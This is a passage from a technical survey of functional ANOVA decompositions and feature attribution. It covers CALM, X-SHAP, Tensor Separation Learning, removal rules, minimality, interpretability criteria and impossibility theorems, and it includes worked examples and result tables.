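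The paper tested CALM on 24 real datasets with the same settings throughout, and counted a win only when the difference exceeded the variation between test folds:

| CALM compared with | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM without pairs | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| EBM with pairs | 1 | 12 | 11 |

CALM closed about a third of the gap between the additive model and XGBoost. It added about eight curves on average, whereas EBM added about 15 heat maps. The two were also compared on artificial functions. When the curve for one input depended on the signs of two others, CALM explained 99% of the variance and EBM with pairs explained 71%. For the smooth interaction log|x2| · sin(πx3/2), CALM explained 96% and EBM with pairs 97%.

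In a user study, 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with a main effect and heat maps. The study did not balance the order of the two formats across participants, so practice may explain part of the difference.

The regions are fairly stable. When CALM was refitted on five overlapping parts of each dataset, 71% of the inputs had the same splitting variables every time. But CALM's contributions are not unique. In the running example, we can give x1 two curves, one for patients with symptom 2 and one for patients without it. Then at (1,1), the intercept is 0.4, x1 contributes 0.6 and x2 contributes nothing. If we give x2 the two curves instead, x2 contributes 0.6 and x1 contributes nothing.

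The decomposition still isn't unique after we choose which input to split. Starting from the version with two curves for x1, we can lower the curve for patients with symptom 2 by 0.2 and raise the curve for patients without it by 0.3. We then add a curve for x2 that is 0.2 with the symptom and −0.3 without it. The predictions don't change and each input's contributions still average to zero, as CALM requires, but x1 now contributes 0.4 and x2 contributes 0.2. The CALM paper leaves uniqueness to future work.

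### Interaction depends on the scale

The Cox model from the section on interaction scores is additive for the logarithm of the hazard but not for the probability of survival. Additive classifiers have the same property. Suppose the log-odds of a disease are −3 + 2x1 + 2x2, where x1 and x2 are risk factors that are absent (0) or present (1). The interaction in the last column is again f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0):

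| Scale | Neither | One | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.24 |
| Logarithm of probability | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.74 |

On the probability scale, the factors seem to reinforce each other. Adding the second factor raises the risk by 46 percentage points if the first is present and by 22 if it is absent. On the logarithmic scale, they seem redundant, because the second factor multiplies the risk by 2.7 if the first is present and by 5.7 if it is absent. All three rows describe the same model, so "these factors interact" is incomplete without a scale. Someone planning for patient numbers probably wants probabilities, but an additive classifier's curves usually show log-odds.

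Changing the output's scale can't remove every interaction. For the function x1x2 on binary inputs, three of the four outputs are equal, and they stay equal on any scale. If an increasing function g rescales the output, the interaction becomes g(1) − g(0), which is never zero. XOR can't become additive either, because raising x1 raises the output when x2 = 0 and lowers it when x2 = 1, and g preserves both directions.

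For positive x1 and x2, the logarithm of the product x1x2 is additive, since log(x1x2) = log x1 + log x2. Lengerich and colleagues mixed the product and its logarithm in the function (1 − λ)·log(x1x2) + λ·x1x2. After purification, the interaction was zero at λ = 0 and grew as λ increased.

X-SHAP, an earlier method by Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle (2020), uses this idea to give scores that multiply to the prediction. It applies the Shapley formula to the logarithm of the output, then converts the results back into factors. An input with no effect gets a factor of 1. Suppose a house costs 100 at the baseline, a good location multiplies the price by 1.5 and a large size multiplies it by 2, giving 300. Ordinary Shapley values are 75 for location and 125 for size, because each includes half of the interaction of 50. X-SHAP gives 1.5 for location and 2 for size, which are the model's own multipliers.

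Bouneder and colleagues adapt a uniqueness theorem from game theory. The theorem requires that the factors multiply to the prediction and that their ratios meet a condition. The method works only for positive outputs. It also creates interactions that are absent on the original scale. For example, the logarithm of x1 + x2 has an interaction even though x1 + x2 is additive.

### Tensor Separation Learning

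Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, argue that sums are the wrong form for models with strong interactions. Besides the cancellation in SHAP scores, they criticize partial dependence plots, which show only main effects. Their example is

x1² · x2 · (1 + x3)

with independent inputs, where x3 averages −1. The last factor averages to zero, so the partial dependence plot of x1 is flat although x1 can change the output a lot. Every model they trained on this function produced a nearly flat plot.

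This is an argument only against sums that stop at main effects. The functional ANOVA of this function includes x1 in two interactions, one with x3 and one with both other inputs. Their argument about length is stronger. A product of ten factors with nonzero averages is one term with ten curves to read, but its functional ANOVA can have 1,024 components.

For a product, the partial dependence plot of an input has the same shape as its factor, scaled by the average of the other factors. Liu and Hiabu count this as an advantage, but it fails when that average is zero, as in their own example. Their method, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), avoids the problem by using only positive factors. The model is a sum of stages, each of which is one product minus another:

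λ₊ · m₊₁(x1) · … · m₊d(xd) − λ₋ · m₋₁(x1) · … · m₋d(xd)

Positive factors, as in TSL, are also easier to read because a larger factor always makes its own product larger. If factors can also be negative, a positive factor for x2 lowers the output whenever the rest of the product is negative.

In each stage, every input has two factors, m₊ and m₋, which Liu and Hiabu combine into two curves. The backbone, √(m₊m₋), is the common size of the factors, and the tilt, ½·ln(m₊/m₋), shows which factor is larger. If b is the product of the backbones and t is the sum of the tilts, the stage equals 2b · sinh(t), where sinh is an increasing function with the same sign as t. The sign of the stage therefore depends only on a sum of single-input curves, much like in an ordinary additive model.

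TSL fits the stages one after another, each to the errors of the previous ones. Liu and Hiabu tested it on 27 regression datasets against EBM, tree ensembles and SepALS, an older method that adds up products without requiring positive factors. Among the readable models, SepALS was best on 13 datasets, and TSL and EBM on five each. The table shows the errors on four of the datasets, with the better of two settings for SepALS:

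| Dataset | EBM | SepALS | TSL, up to 2 stages | TSL, up to 10 stages | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobility | 20.2 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 682 | 1,136 | 624 | 369 |
| California housing | 48,866 | 62,162 | 54,558 | 49,376 | 44,971 |
| Red wine | 0.599 | 0.611 | 0.621 | 0.644 | 0.559 |

Products clearly suit some data. On the social mobility data, which are known to be additive on a logarithmic scale, both product models had about half of XGBoost's error. On the wine data, EBM beat both product models. These results come from a single split of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

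The more accurate version is harder to read. With eight inputs, ten stages can have 160 curves. Stages can also correct each other, as components of a sum do. In a two-stage model of California house prices, the first stage has peaks at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. Where a longitude peak crosses the latitude peak inland, the first stage predicts high prices in thinly populated areas such as desert. The second stage subtracts these high prices, so reading the first stage alone would be misleading.

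### Different products for the same function

Liu and Hiabu give three reasons why TSL's factors aren't unique. The simplest is that doubling one factor and halving another leaves their product unchanged. They remove this freedom by scaling each factor so that its logarithm averages to zero.

Gaps in the data are harder to deal with. Suppose x1 and x2 are always both negative or both positive. On the negative side, we can multiply the factor of x1 by any positive number and divide the factor of x2 by the same number. This changes the shapes of both curves but leaves every prediction for real data the same. Only cases where x1 and x2 have opposite signs could rule out this rescaling, and the data contain no such cases.

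Noise is the third reason, because different products can have nearly the same error. TSL fits each stage several times on resampled data, and in one case the fits produced two distinct sets of curves. The algorithm picks one fit as a reference, discards those that differ too much from it and averages the rest. The result is a single answer, but Liu and Hiabu warn that the factors "should not in general be interpreted as uniquely recoverable objects".

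With two inputs, factors can be ambiguous even without noise or gaps. The function x1 + x2 + x1x2 from the first section is a difference of two products:

(1 + x1)(1 + x2) − 1

But it also equals

[(8 + 5x1)(8 + 5x2) − (8 + 3x1)(8 + 3x2)] / 16

For inputs between 0 and 1, all the factors in both forms are positive, so both are valid TSL stages. Rescaling can't turn one into the other, because the product on the right is constant in the first form but grows with both inputs in the second.

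## What the decompositions share and where they differ

A function can be written as a sum of components in many ways, just as it can be written as a difference of products in many ways. For sums, one theorem covers every version. It also helps separate what depends on the choice of decomposition from what doesn't.

### Every decomposition comes from a removal rule

As the first section mentioned, Gevaert and Saeys prove that every decomposition comes from some removal rule. The proof constructs the rule. Take any functions g_S that add up to the model, each depending only on its own group, and let the output with only the inputs in T present be

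v(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} g_S(x_S)

Removing an input deletes every component that contains it. This is a valid removal rule because v(T) depends only on the inputs in T and equals f(x) when all inputs are present. Inclusion–exclusion then recovers the original functions, with v(∅) = g_∅, v({1}) − v(∅) = g_1, and so on up to the largest group. Conversely, every removal rule gives a valid decomposition, because each component f_S depends only on the inputs in S and the components add up to f(x).

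Choosing a decomposition therefore means choosing a definition of "absent". Two analysts who report interactions of 0.3 and 0.12 for the same patient have made different assumptions, stated or not, about what the model would output if one of the symptoms were unknown.

The theorem guarantees that a removal rule exists, but the rule may not correspond to a realistic way of hiding an input. In the running example, f = x1x2, the model outputs 0 for every patient without symptom 1. If we hide symptom 2 from the model, the output for such a patient is still 0, whatever baseline or average over x2 we use. But hierarchical orthogonality gives 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08, and the generalized Wick decomposition gives 0.1, as an earlier section showed.

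### The smallest list of groups

Some properties of a function f do not depend on how we define an absent input. Gevaert and Saeys describe these properties using dependency structures. A dependency structure is a list of groups of inputs, none contained in another, such that f is a sum of functions that each depend only on one group in the list.

For x1 + x2x3, the groups {1} and {2,3} are enough. The list {1,2} and {2,3} also works, as does the single group {1,2,3}, because x1 counts as a function of any group of inputs that includes it. Writing the function as 2x1 + (x2x3 − x1) uses {1} and {1,2,3}, but this list reduces to {1,2,3} because {1,2,3} contains {1}. The smallest list is {1} and {2,3}, since each of its groups fits inside a group of every other list that works.

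Every function on a full grid, where all combinations of input values are possible, has exactly one smallest list, called its minimal dependency structure. To see why, suppose that A and B are two different lists and that neither can shrink any further. Then B contains a group U that doesn't fit inside any group of A. Write f once with the groups of A and once with those of B, and solve for the component of U:

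g_U = (all the functions from A) − (the other functions from B)

No group on the right contains all of U. If we fix the inputs outside U at some values, the left side doesn't change, and every term on the right becomes a function of only some of the inputs in U. We could therefore replace g_U with functions of smaller groups, so B could shrink after all.

The minimal dependency structure shows which inputs the function uses, because an input appears in it exactly when changing that input can change the output. It also shows which inputs have to appear together. It does not show how large the effects are. The functions x1 + x2x3 + 0.001·x1x2x3 and x1x2x3 both have the single group {1,2,3}. Few large neural networks are likely to have an interaction that is exactly zero, so their structure is probably one group of all the inputs.

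With two inputs, f_12(1,1) − f_12(1,0) − f_12(0,1) + f_12(0,0) is also the same in every decomposition, because constants and main effects cancel, as in the first section. In the running example it is 1, which is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 under the marginal rule and −0.067 + 0.4 + 0.267 + 0.4 under the conditional rule, where the interaction at (1,1) is negative. The two rules give the same value for how much symptom 2 changes the effect of symptom 1, but they differ in which patients have a positive interaction.

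### A test for unnecessary interactions

A minimal decomposition never includes an interaction that the function can be written without. More precisely, if f can be written so that no component involves every input in a group Z, then no component of the minimal decomposition does either. The largest groups with nonzero components are therefore exactly the minimal dependency structure. Minimal decompositions can still differ in which smaller groups have nonzero components. For x1x2, changing the baseline changed the number of nonzero components, but {1,2} was always the largest group.

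Gevaert and Saeys prove a simpler test for minimality, which would be impossible to check directly for every function and every group. The test applies to linear decompositions, in which the components of a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sums of the functions' components. A linear decomposition is minimal exactly when it assigns zero to every group that contains an input the function does not depend on.

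A minimal decomposition passes the test because, if f ignores an input, we can write f without any component that contains it. Conversely, suppose a decomposition passes the test and f is a sum of functions h_U, where no group U contains all of Z. Each h_U ignores at least one input in Z, so none of its components contains that input, and none contains all of Z. Because the decomposition is linear, adding these components gives the components of f, so none of those contains all of Z either.

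Linearity is essential because, without it, a procedure can give nothing to ignored inputs and still report x1 + x2 as a pure interaction. One such procedure uses a fixed baseline if the function ignores some input and otherwise puts the whole output into the largest group.

In terms of removal rules, the test asks whether removing an ignored input ever changes the output:

- Fixed baseline: replacing an ignored input with its baseline value changes nothing, so the decomposition is minimal.
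- Marginal rule: it makes no difference whether an ignored input keeps its value or takes another patient's, so the decomposition is minimal.
- Conditional rule: an ignored input can carry information about the others, so the decomposition is not minimal. This is why the model x1 received a main effect of x2 and an interaction that cancels it when the inputs were correlated.

Kuo and colleagues had already proved minimality for the special case where the rule removes inputs one at a time and the order doesn't matter. Fixed baselines and independent averaging work this way. The marginal rule doesn't, because it samples the absent inputs jointly. In the running example, removing both symptoms at once gives an average output of 0.4, while removing one and then the other gives 0.3.

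Gevaert and Saeys prove that a linear decomposition removes inputs one at a time in this sense exactly when decomposing a component again leaves it unchanged. In the running example, applying the marginal rule to its own interaction gives a constant of 0.2, two main effects of −0.1 and the same interaction as before, so by the rule's own standard the interaction also contains simpler effects.

An interaction can pass this check without being pure in the everyday sense. The trivial decomposition passes it for every function. With two inputs, the generalized Wick decomposition also passes, although its interaction in the running example still contains a little of the effect of symptom 2. Gevaert and Saeys regard defining a pure interaction precisely as an open problem. Hierarchical orthogonality is one candidate, but whether an interaction meets it depends on the population as well as the function.

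### Missing combinations

The proof that the minimal dependency structure is unique works by fixing the inputs outside a group and varying those inside it freely. This requires a full grid, where every combination of input values is allowed. Without a full grid, a function can have several smallest lists of groups.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for red cars and 0 for all others, and its inputs are the columns red, blue and white, exactly one of which is 1. The output equals the red column, so the list {red} is enough to compute it. The output also equals 1 minus the blue column minus the white column, so the list {blue}, {white} is enough too. Nothing can be removed from either list, and neither list contains the other.

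Missing combinations can also hide an interaction. In the earlier example where no patient has symptom 1 without symptom 2, x1x2 equals x1 for every patient, so it requires only the group {1}, whereas on the full grid it requires {1,2}.

Anyone with access to the model can run it on the missing combinations, which restores a unique structure. But the structure then depends on outputs that can't be checked against any real case.

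### Sorting existing methods

The removal rule is only one of the choices behind a published score. Fumagalli and colleagues sort explanation methods by three main choices. One is the removal rule, which can be a baseline, the marginal rule or the conditional rule. Another is how much of the interactions a score includes:

- A pure effect includes none of the interactions with other inputs. For a single input it is the main effect, v({i}) − v(∅).
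- A partial effect includes a share of each interaction, as the Shapley value does.
- A full effect includes every interaction in full. For a single input it is the drop in v when we remove that input from the complete set.

The remaining choice is whether to explain the model's output for one case, the variance of its output over the population, or its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth.

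The effect of symptom 1 at (1,1) shows how the removal rule and the treatment of interactions combine:

| Removal rule | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.333 |

The scores rise from left to right when the interaction is positive and fall when it is negative. A gap between the pure and full effects therefore indicates interactions in the game, though interactions of opposite sign can cancel and leave no gap.

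The next table compares some common methods. Occlusion replaces one input with a baseline value and records the change in the output. SAGE applies the Shapley value to a model's loss.

| Method | Removal rule | Interactions | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Baseline | Full | Output |
| Partial dependence plot | Marginal | Pure | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal | Partial | Output |
| First-order Sobol' index | Independent inputs | Pure | Variance |
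| Total Sobol' index | Independent inputs | Full | Variance |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Full | Loss |
| SAGE | Conditional in theory, marginal in practice | Partial | Loss |

Two methods can therefore disagree for several reasons at once. Occlusion and KernelSHAP, for example, differ in both how they remove inputs and how they treat interactions, so a difference between their scores doesn't by itself mean that the inputs interact.

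Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the choices with a linear regression that includes interaction terms. The true function is 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, which ignores a fourth input. When every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional rule gave all four inputs, including the unused one, equally large pure effects. The full effects were small because, when one input was removed, the other three still contained most of its information. An analyst could conclude from the pure effects that every input matters, or from the full effects that hardly any does.

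In another example, a language model rated the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of the word "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive, probably because it had strong positive order-2 interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

The same distinction appeared for variance in a boosted-tree model of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with location. Latitude and longitude had a negative pairwise score, which the paper interprets as redundancy. But when inputs are correlated, such a score also includes covariances between components, so it can be negative even if the way the model combines the two inputs adds to the variance.

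The choices also affect how much computation is needed. A pure or full effect of one input requires two values of the game v, a pure or full interaction of s inputs requires 2^s, and an exact partial effect generally requires all 2^d. Computing each value takes one run of the model with a baseline, but the marginal rule requires averaging over many runs.

The classification's removal rules don't include hierarchical orthogonality or the generalized Wick decomposition. But by the representation theorem, each defines a game, so each also has pure, partial and full effects. Under hierarchical orthogonality, these effects are 0.32, 0.38 and 0.44 for symptom 1.

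### The running example under every rule

For each decomposition, the table gives the split of the output at (1,1), the condition that singles out the decomposition, and its main weakness. "Independent averaging" treats the symptoms as independent although they are correlated.

| Rule | Constant | x1 | x2 | Interaction | What makes it unique | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A component is zero if any of its inputs is at its baseline | Another baseline gives another split |
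| Independent averaging | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A component averages to zero over each of its inputs | Correlation invalidates the variance split and brings in impossible cases |
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | For any group, the components that share an input with it average to zero together | Impossible cases affect the result |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.267 | −0.067 | The components inside any group add up to the average output given its inputs | Unused inputs can get components |
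| Hierarchical orthogonality | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 | A component is uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its inputs | Exact copies, and some patterns of missing combinations, allow many solutions |
| Generalized Wick | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Components average to zero, and main effects have the same shape as under the marginal rule | Impossible cases affect the result, and larger groups take far more averages |

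The condition for the marginal rule comes from Hiabu and colleagues, who prove that exactly one decomposition meets it. In the running example, with x2 held fixed, the main effect of x1 averages −0.1 over x1 and the interaction averages 0.1, so their sum averages to zero.

Only hierarchical orthogonality can fail to determine a unique decomposition. The other five rules are explicit formulas, so each always gives one answer once we fix the baseline or the population and can compute the outputs and averages it requires. The weaknesses of these five rules are in how their answers can be interpreted.

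Hierarchical orthogonality is also harder to compute. Under the marginal and conditional rules, we can compute each component once we have the components of smaller groups. With correlated inputs, a hierarchically orthogonal component also depends on the components of overlapping groups, as *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) shows. In the running example, the main effect of x1 equals its marginal main effect minus the interaction averaged over x2 in the whole population. At x1 = 1 that average is 0.6 × 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.48 = −0.12, so the main effect is 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32. The interaction in turn depends on the main effects, so we have to solve for all the components together.

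Some of the differences in the table come only from where each decomposition sets an effect's zero. When symptom 1 goes from absent to present, its main effect rises by 0.6 under independent averaging, the marginal rule and the generalized Wick decomposition, although their rows list values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. It rises by 0.64 under hierarchical orthogonality, by 0.8 under the conditional rule and not at all with baseline (0,0).

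## Which decompositions count as interpretable

A unique decomposition can still be unreadable, and researchers have no agreed test for whether people can read one. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), a study of how demanding people find the curves of additive models, notes that interpretability lacks a clear definition. It follows Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in treating interpretability as something to measure in people. Most work on decompositions instead checks properties of the explanation.

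### Six criteria

Six criteria recur in this literature:

1. Few inputs per component. Additive models usually stop at pairs.
2. Few components. The work on sparse interactions in language models relies on this criterion.
3. No unnecessary interactions, which is the minimality that Gevaert and Saeys study.
4. An exact sum. The parts add up to the output, or to its difference from a baseline, as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do.
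5. Stability. The explanation changes little when someone retrains the model or slightly alters the input.
6. Success on a task. People do something better with the explanation than without it.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping explanations short. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, cites a study by Narayanan and co-authors in which longer explanations and repeated variables made the 100 participants slower and less satisfied.

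*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures stability by how much the scores change, on average, after small changes to the input, the merging of redundant inputs, retraining, or a mild shift in the data. An average change of Δ gives a reliability of 1/(1 + Δ). SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often unstable in the paper's tests. But stability alone proves little, since a method that gives every input the same score in every model would have a reliability of 1.

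If interpretability is judged by people's success on a task, the result depends a lot on which task is used. In *CoAX* (2026), 335 people tried to predict an AI system's decisions with no explanation, with importance scores or with signed attributions. The study excluded another 165 people, a third of everyone recruited, because they failed a simple comprehension test after a tutorial. Some of them may just not have been paying attention.

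*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, which introduced CALM, proposes that a reader should be able to tell from a model's plots how much an input contributes to a prediction, how the prediction changes if the input changes, and whether raising the input always raises the prediction. A purely additive model shows all three in one curve per input, but heat maps for pairs of inputs make them much harder to work out. In the bike-rental model with heat maps, moving from 8 to 10 am on a working day usually lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals, depending on the other inputs. CALM gives a single figure, 353, which is easier to read partly because CALM leaves out some of the variation between working days.

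### Where the criteria conflict

Consider two models with ten inputs, each 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 only when all ten inputs are 1. Parity outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so changing any one input always flips the output. XOR is the parity of two inputs. The number of nonzero components depends on the rule:

| Model | Baseline of zeros | Functional ANOVA, inputs independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 |
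|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1,024 |
| Parity | 1,023 | 2 |

Each rule gives a short list of components for one model and a very long list for the other. The short lists also fail the criterion of few inputs per component, since each contains a component that involves all ten inputs.

Stopping at pairs doesn't solve this. For the parity of ten inputs, with a baseline of zeros and every input set to 1, the ten main effects are 1 each and the 45 pairwise interactions are −2 each. They add up to −80, but the model's output is 0. An interaction index can restore the exact sum, but its scores for single inputs and pairs then also include parts of larger interactions, as the four-key example showed.

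Requiring an exact sum can also conflict with stability. Suppose two columns contain the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, the model uses both equally, and together they raise the output by 1. If the scores must treat the columns equally and sum exactly, each column gets 0.5. If we merge them, the merged column gets 1. The method then fails Sengupta and colleagues' test for redundant inputs, which compares this 1 with the 0.5 that the remaining column had before. Scoring the two columns as a group from the start avoids the problem.

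### How much low-order components capture

Stopping at pairs works well if interactions among three or more inputs hardly matter, an expectation statisticians call the sparsity-of-effects principle. A related idea, the reluctance principle, is to prefer a lower-order effect whenever it explains the output about as well as a higher-order one.

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues tested this expectation on six tabular datasets. They trained several kinds of model and estimated the hierarchically orthogonal components up to order 1 or 2. The table shows the share of variance in each model's output that these components reproduced, with the order in parentheses.

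| Dataset (inputs) | XGBoost | Neural network | EBM | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing (8) | 0.92 (2) | 0.91 (2) | 0.96 (2) | – |
| California housing (8) | 0.86 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.89 (2) | 0.94 (1) |
| Census income (14) | 0.91 (1) | 0.94 (1) | 0.90 (1) | – |
| Electrical grid (12) | 0.89 (2) | 0.95 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (1) |
| Diabetes (8) | 0.85 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 0.97 (2) | 1.00 (1) |
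| Superconductivity (81) | 0.86 (1) | 0.89 (1) | 0.88 (1) | – |

Low-order components captured at least 85% of the variance in every case. The true share may be higher, because the method makes estimation errors. An EBM has no interactions above pairs, so an exact order-2 decomposition would capture all of its variance. On California housing, the estimate captured only 89% of it, and only 94% of the variance of a neural additive model, which has only main effects. Some of the 14% missing for XGBoost on the same data is therefore probably estimation error.

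These are all tables with at most 81 inputs. For long texts, SPEX left between a quarter and half of the variation unexplained, even though it could use interactions of any order. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls the gap between additive models and black-box models "extremely large" for practical image and language tasks. It suggests training an additive model on the same data before relying on one score per input. If the additive model matches the black box's accuracy, or can easily learn to reproduce its predictions, SHAP is generally trustworthy there. Reproducing the predictions is the safer test, because two equally accurate models can work differently, as the simulation with interchangeable inputs showed in the section on additive models.

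Parity is the worst case. If the ten inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the components up to order nine capture none of the variance, so someone who saw only those components would conclude that no input matters.

How well main effects explain parity depends on the population. If each input equals 1 in 1% of cases, main effects capture 83% of the variance, because usually at most one input is 1 and parity then equals the sum of the inputs. But when exactly two inputs are 1, the main effects predict about 1.7 and the true output is 0. The share of variance is an average over the population, so a high share doesn't guarantee a good explanation of an unusual case.

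### Scores that cannot tell up from down

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can learn from one score per input about how the model behaves near a given case. For example, would raising this applicant's income help, and does the model react at all to a watermark on an X-ray? Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

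- Complete: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average over the baseline distribution.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. For a model of a single input, completeness alone determines the score. Here are three such models, with a baseline of 0 and the point x = 1:

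| Model for x up to 0.5 | Model for x above 0.5 | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 1 | Output rises |
| 3x | 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
| 2x | 1 | 1 | No change |

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so x gets the same score in each. We can also give x any score we like without changing the first model's behavior near x = 1, by changing only its output at 0.

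The theorem generalizes this example. It fixes a point, one of its inputs x_j, a distance δ, a baseline distribution and two possible ways the output could vary while x_j stays within δ of its current value. A user sees the scores and decides which of the two is true. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. x_j can vary continuously over a range that extends beyond x_j ± δ on both sides, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to the part of this range outside x_j ± δ.
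2. The set of models the user considers possible is rich enough. For each of the two behaviors, it contains every function that follows that behavior while x_j is within δ and continues elsewhere as a continuous, piecewise linear function with two pieces.

The usual baselines meet the first assumption, and neural networks of moderate size with the common ReLU activation can meet the second. Let specificity be the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first behavior is true, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

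specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, and a perfect test would reach 2. Interaction scores wouldn't help either, because the three models in the table each use only one input. Their interaction scores are therefore all zero, at least with a fixed baseline or the marginal rule.

This result describes the worst case, which trained networks are not, so Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result. They consider models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is a standard normal variable and the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. The score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and half of these models.

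They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. They used the explanations to judge which direction of change in an input raises the output and whether the model is sensitive to that input, then found the true answers by varying single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on both questions in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the point, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

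Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. That inference can be wrong. In the drug-and-marker example from the section on Shapley values, the drug scored zero even though stopping it would have helped the patient.

The theorem leaves several options open. For a small enough change, the gradient always distinguishes a sensitive input from an insensitive one. For larger changes, we can run the model at random points in the range. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds L and its output changes by at least ε somewhere in a range of length δ. Then the output differs from its original value over a length of at least ε/L, so each random query detects the change with probability at least ε/(Lδ). If that probability is 10%, 22 queries give a 90% chance of detecting the change. The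 number of queries grows quickly when several inputs change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten pixels that takes about 20,000 queries.

The theorem is also limited to scores at one point and doesn't cover components as functions. The components of a full decomposition add up to the model everywhere, so their curves and heat maps show how the output changes with the inputs. In a purely additive model, the curve for income shows whether a higher income raises the output. Similarly, a full list of dividends reproduces every masked output, so it gives the effect of replacing any inputs with their baseline values, but not the effect of changing them to values in between.

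### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study a different problem, the ranking of inputs by their overall importance. They describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect, since SHAP has both. Their own theorem uses "complete" in another sense. It concerns three properties of a ranking:

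- Faithful: if a model gives input j more importance than input k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that the inputs form correlated groups, and that for any two inputs in a group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Under these assumptions, no ranking has all three properties.

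The proof starts from completeness, which requires the ranking to put one of the two inputs first, say j. Stability requires the same order for every model. But one of the models gives k more importance than j, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

Exact copies are the simplest case. If x2 always equals x1, a model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2 make identical predictions, but the order of importance of the inputs is reversed. Caraker and colleagues argue that any correlation above zero is enough for such reversals if training is random and treats the inputs alike. Their argument holds only if the data are also symmetric in the two inputs. Suppose the target is x1, and x2 is a noisy copy of it. The inputs are highly correlated, but every accurate model relies mainly on x1, so the ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

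If two inputs really are interchangeable, either order of importance is equally likely. In one breast cancer dataset, retraining reversed the order of such a pair 48% of the time. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The difference in importance between correlated inputs depends on the type of model. The lasso, a linear method, tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest, so one input can get all the importance. Random forests approach equal shares as the number of trees grows. For boosted trees, the theory predicts a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the favored input and the others, where ρ is the correlation. This ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. In simulations, the trees used the favored input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others, depending on tree depth.

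DASH, the proposed solution, gives up completeness by allowing ties between inputs. It trains the model at least 25 times with different random seeds, averages each input's importance and reports a tie when the difference between two inputs is small compared with its variation between runs. Distinguishing two inputs requires about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference in their importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between runs. If the difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, this is about 68 models. Interchangeable inputs stay tied however many models we train.

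DASH describes what training tends to produce, not the model in use. Suppose a lender's model relies on income and ignores the debt-to-income ratio, but half of all retrained models would do the reverse. DASH rates the two inputs as equally important. That rating is useful to someone studying what drives defaults, but a rejected applicant needs to know which input the lender's model relied on.

The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking of inputs for one fixed model, as long as the ranking can change when the model is retrained. It also allows a stable ranking of groups, with correlated inputs scored together. It doesn't affect whether a decomposition is unique, because it concerns comparisons between different models, while each decomposition theorem concerns a single model.

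### Tests with people

Early studies favored additive models. *NODE-GAM* (2021) summarizes a 2020 study in which Kaur and co-authors compared additive models with SHAP explanations of other models. People answered questions more accurately with the additive models, were more confident in the explanations and found them less demanding.

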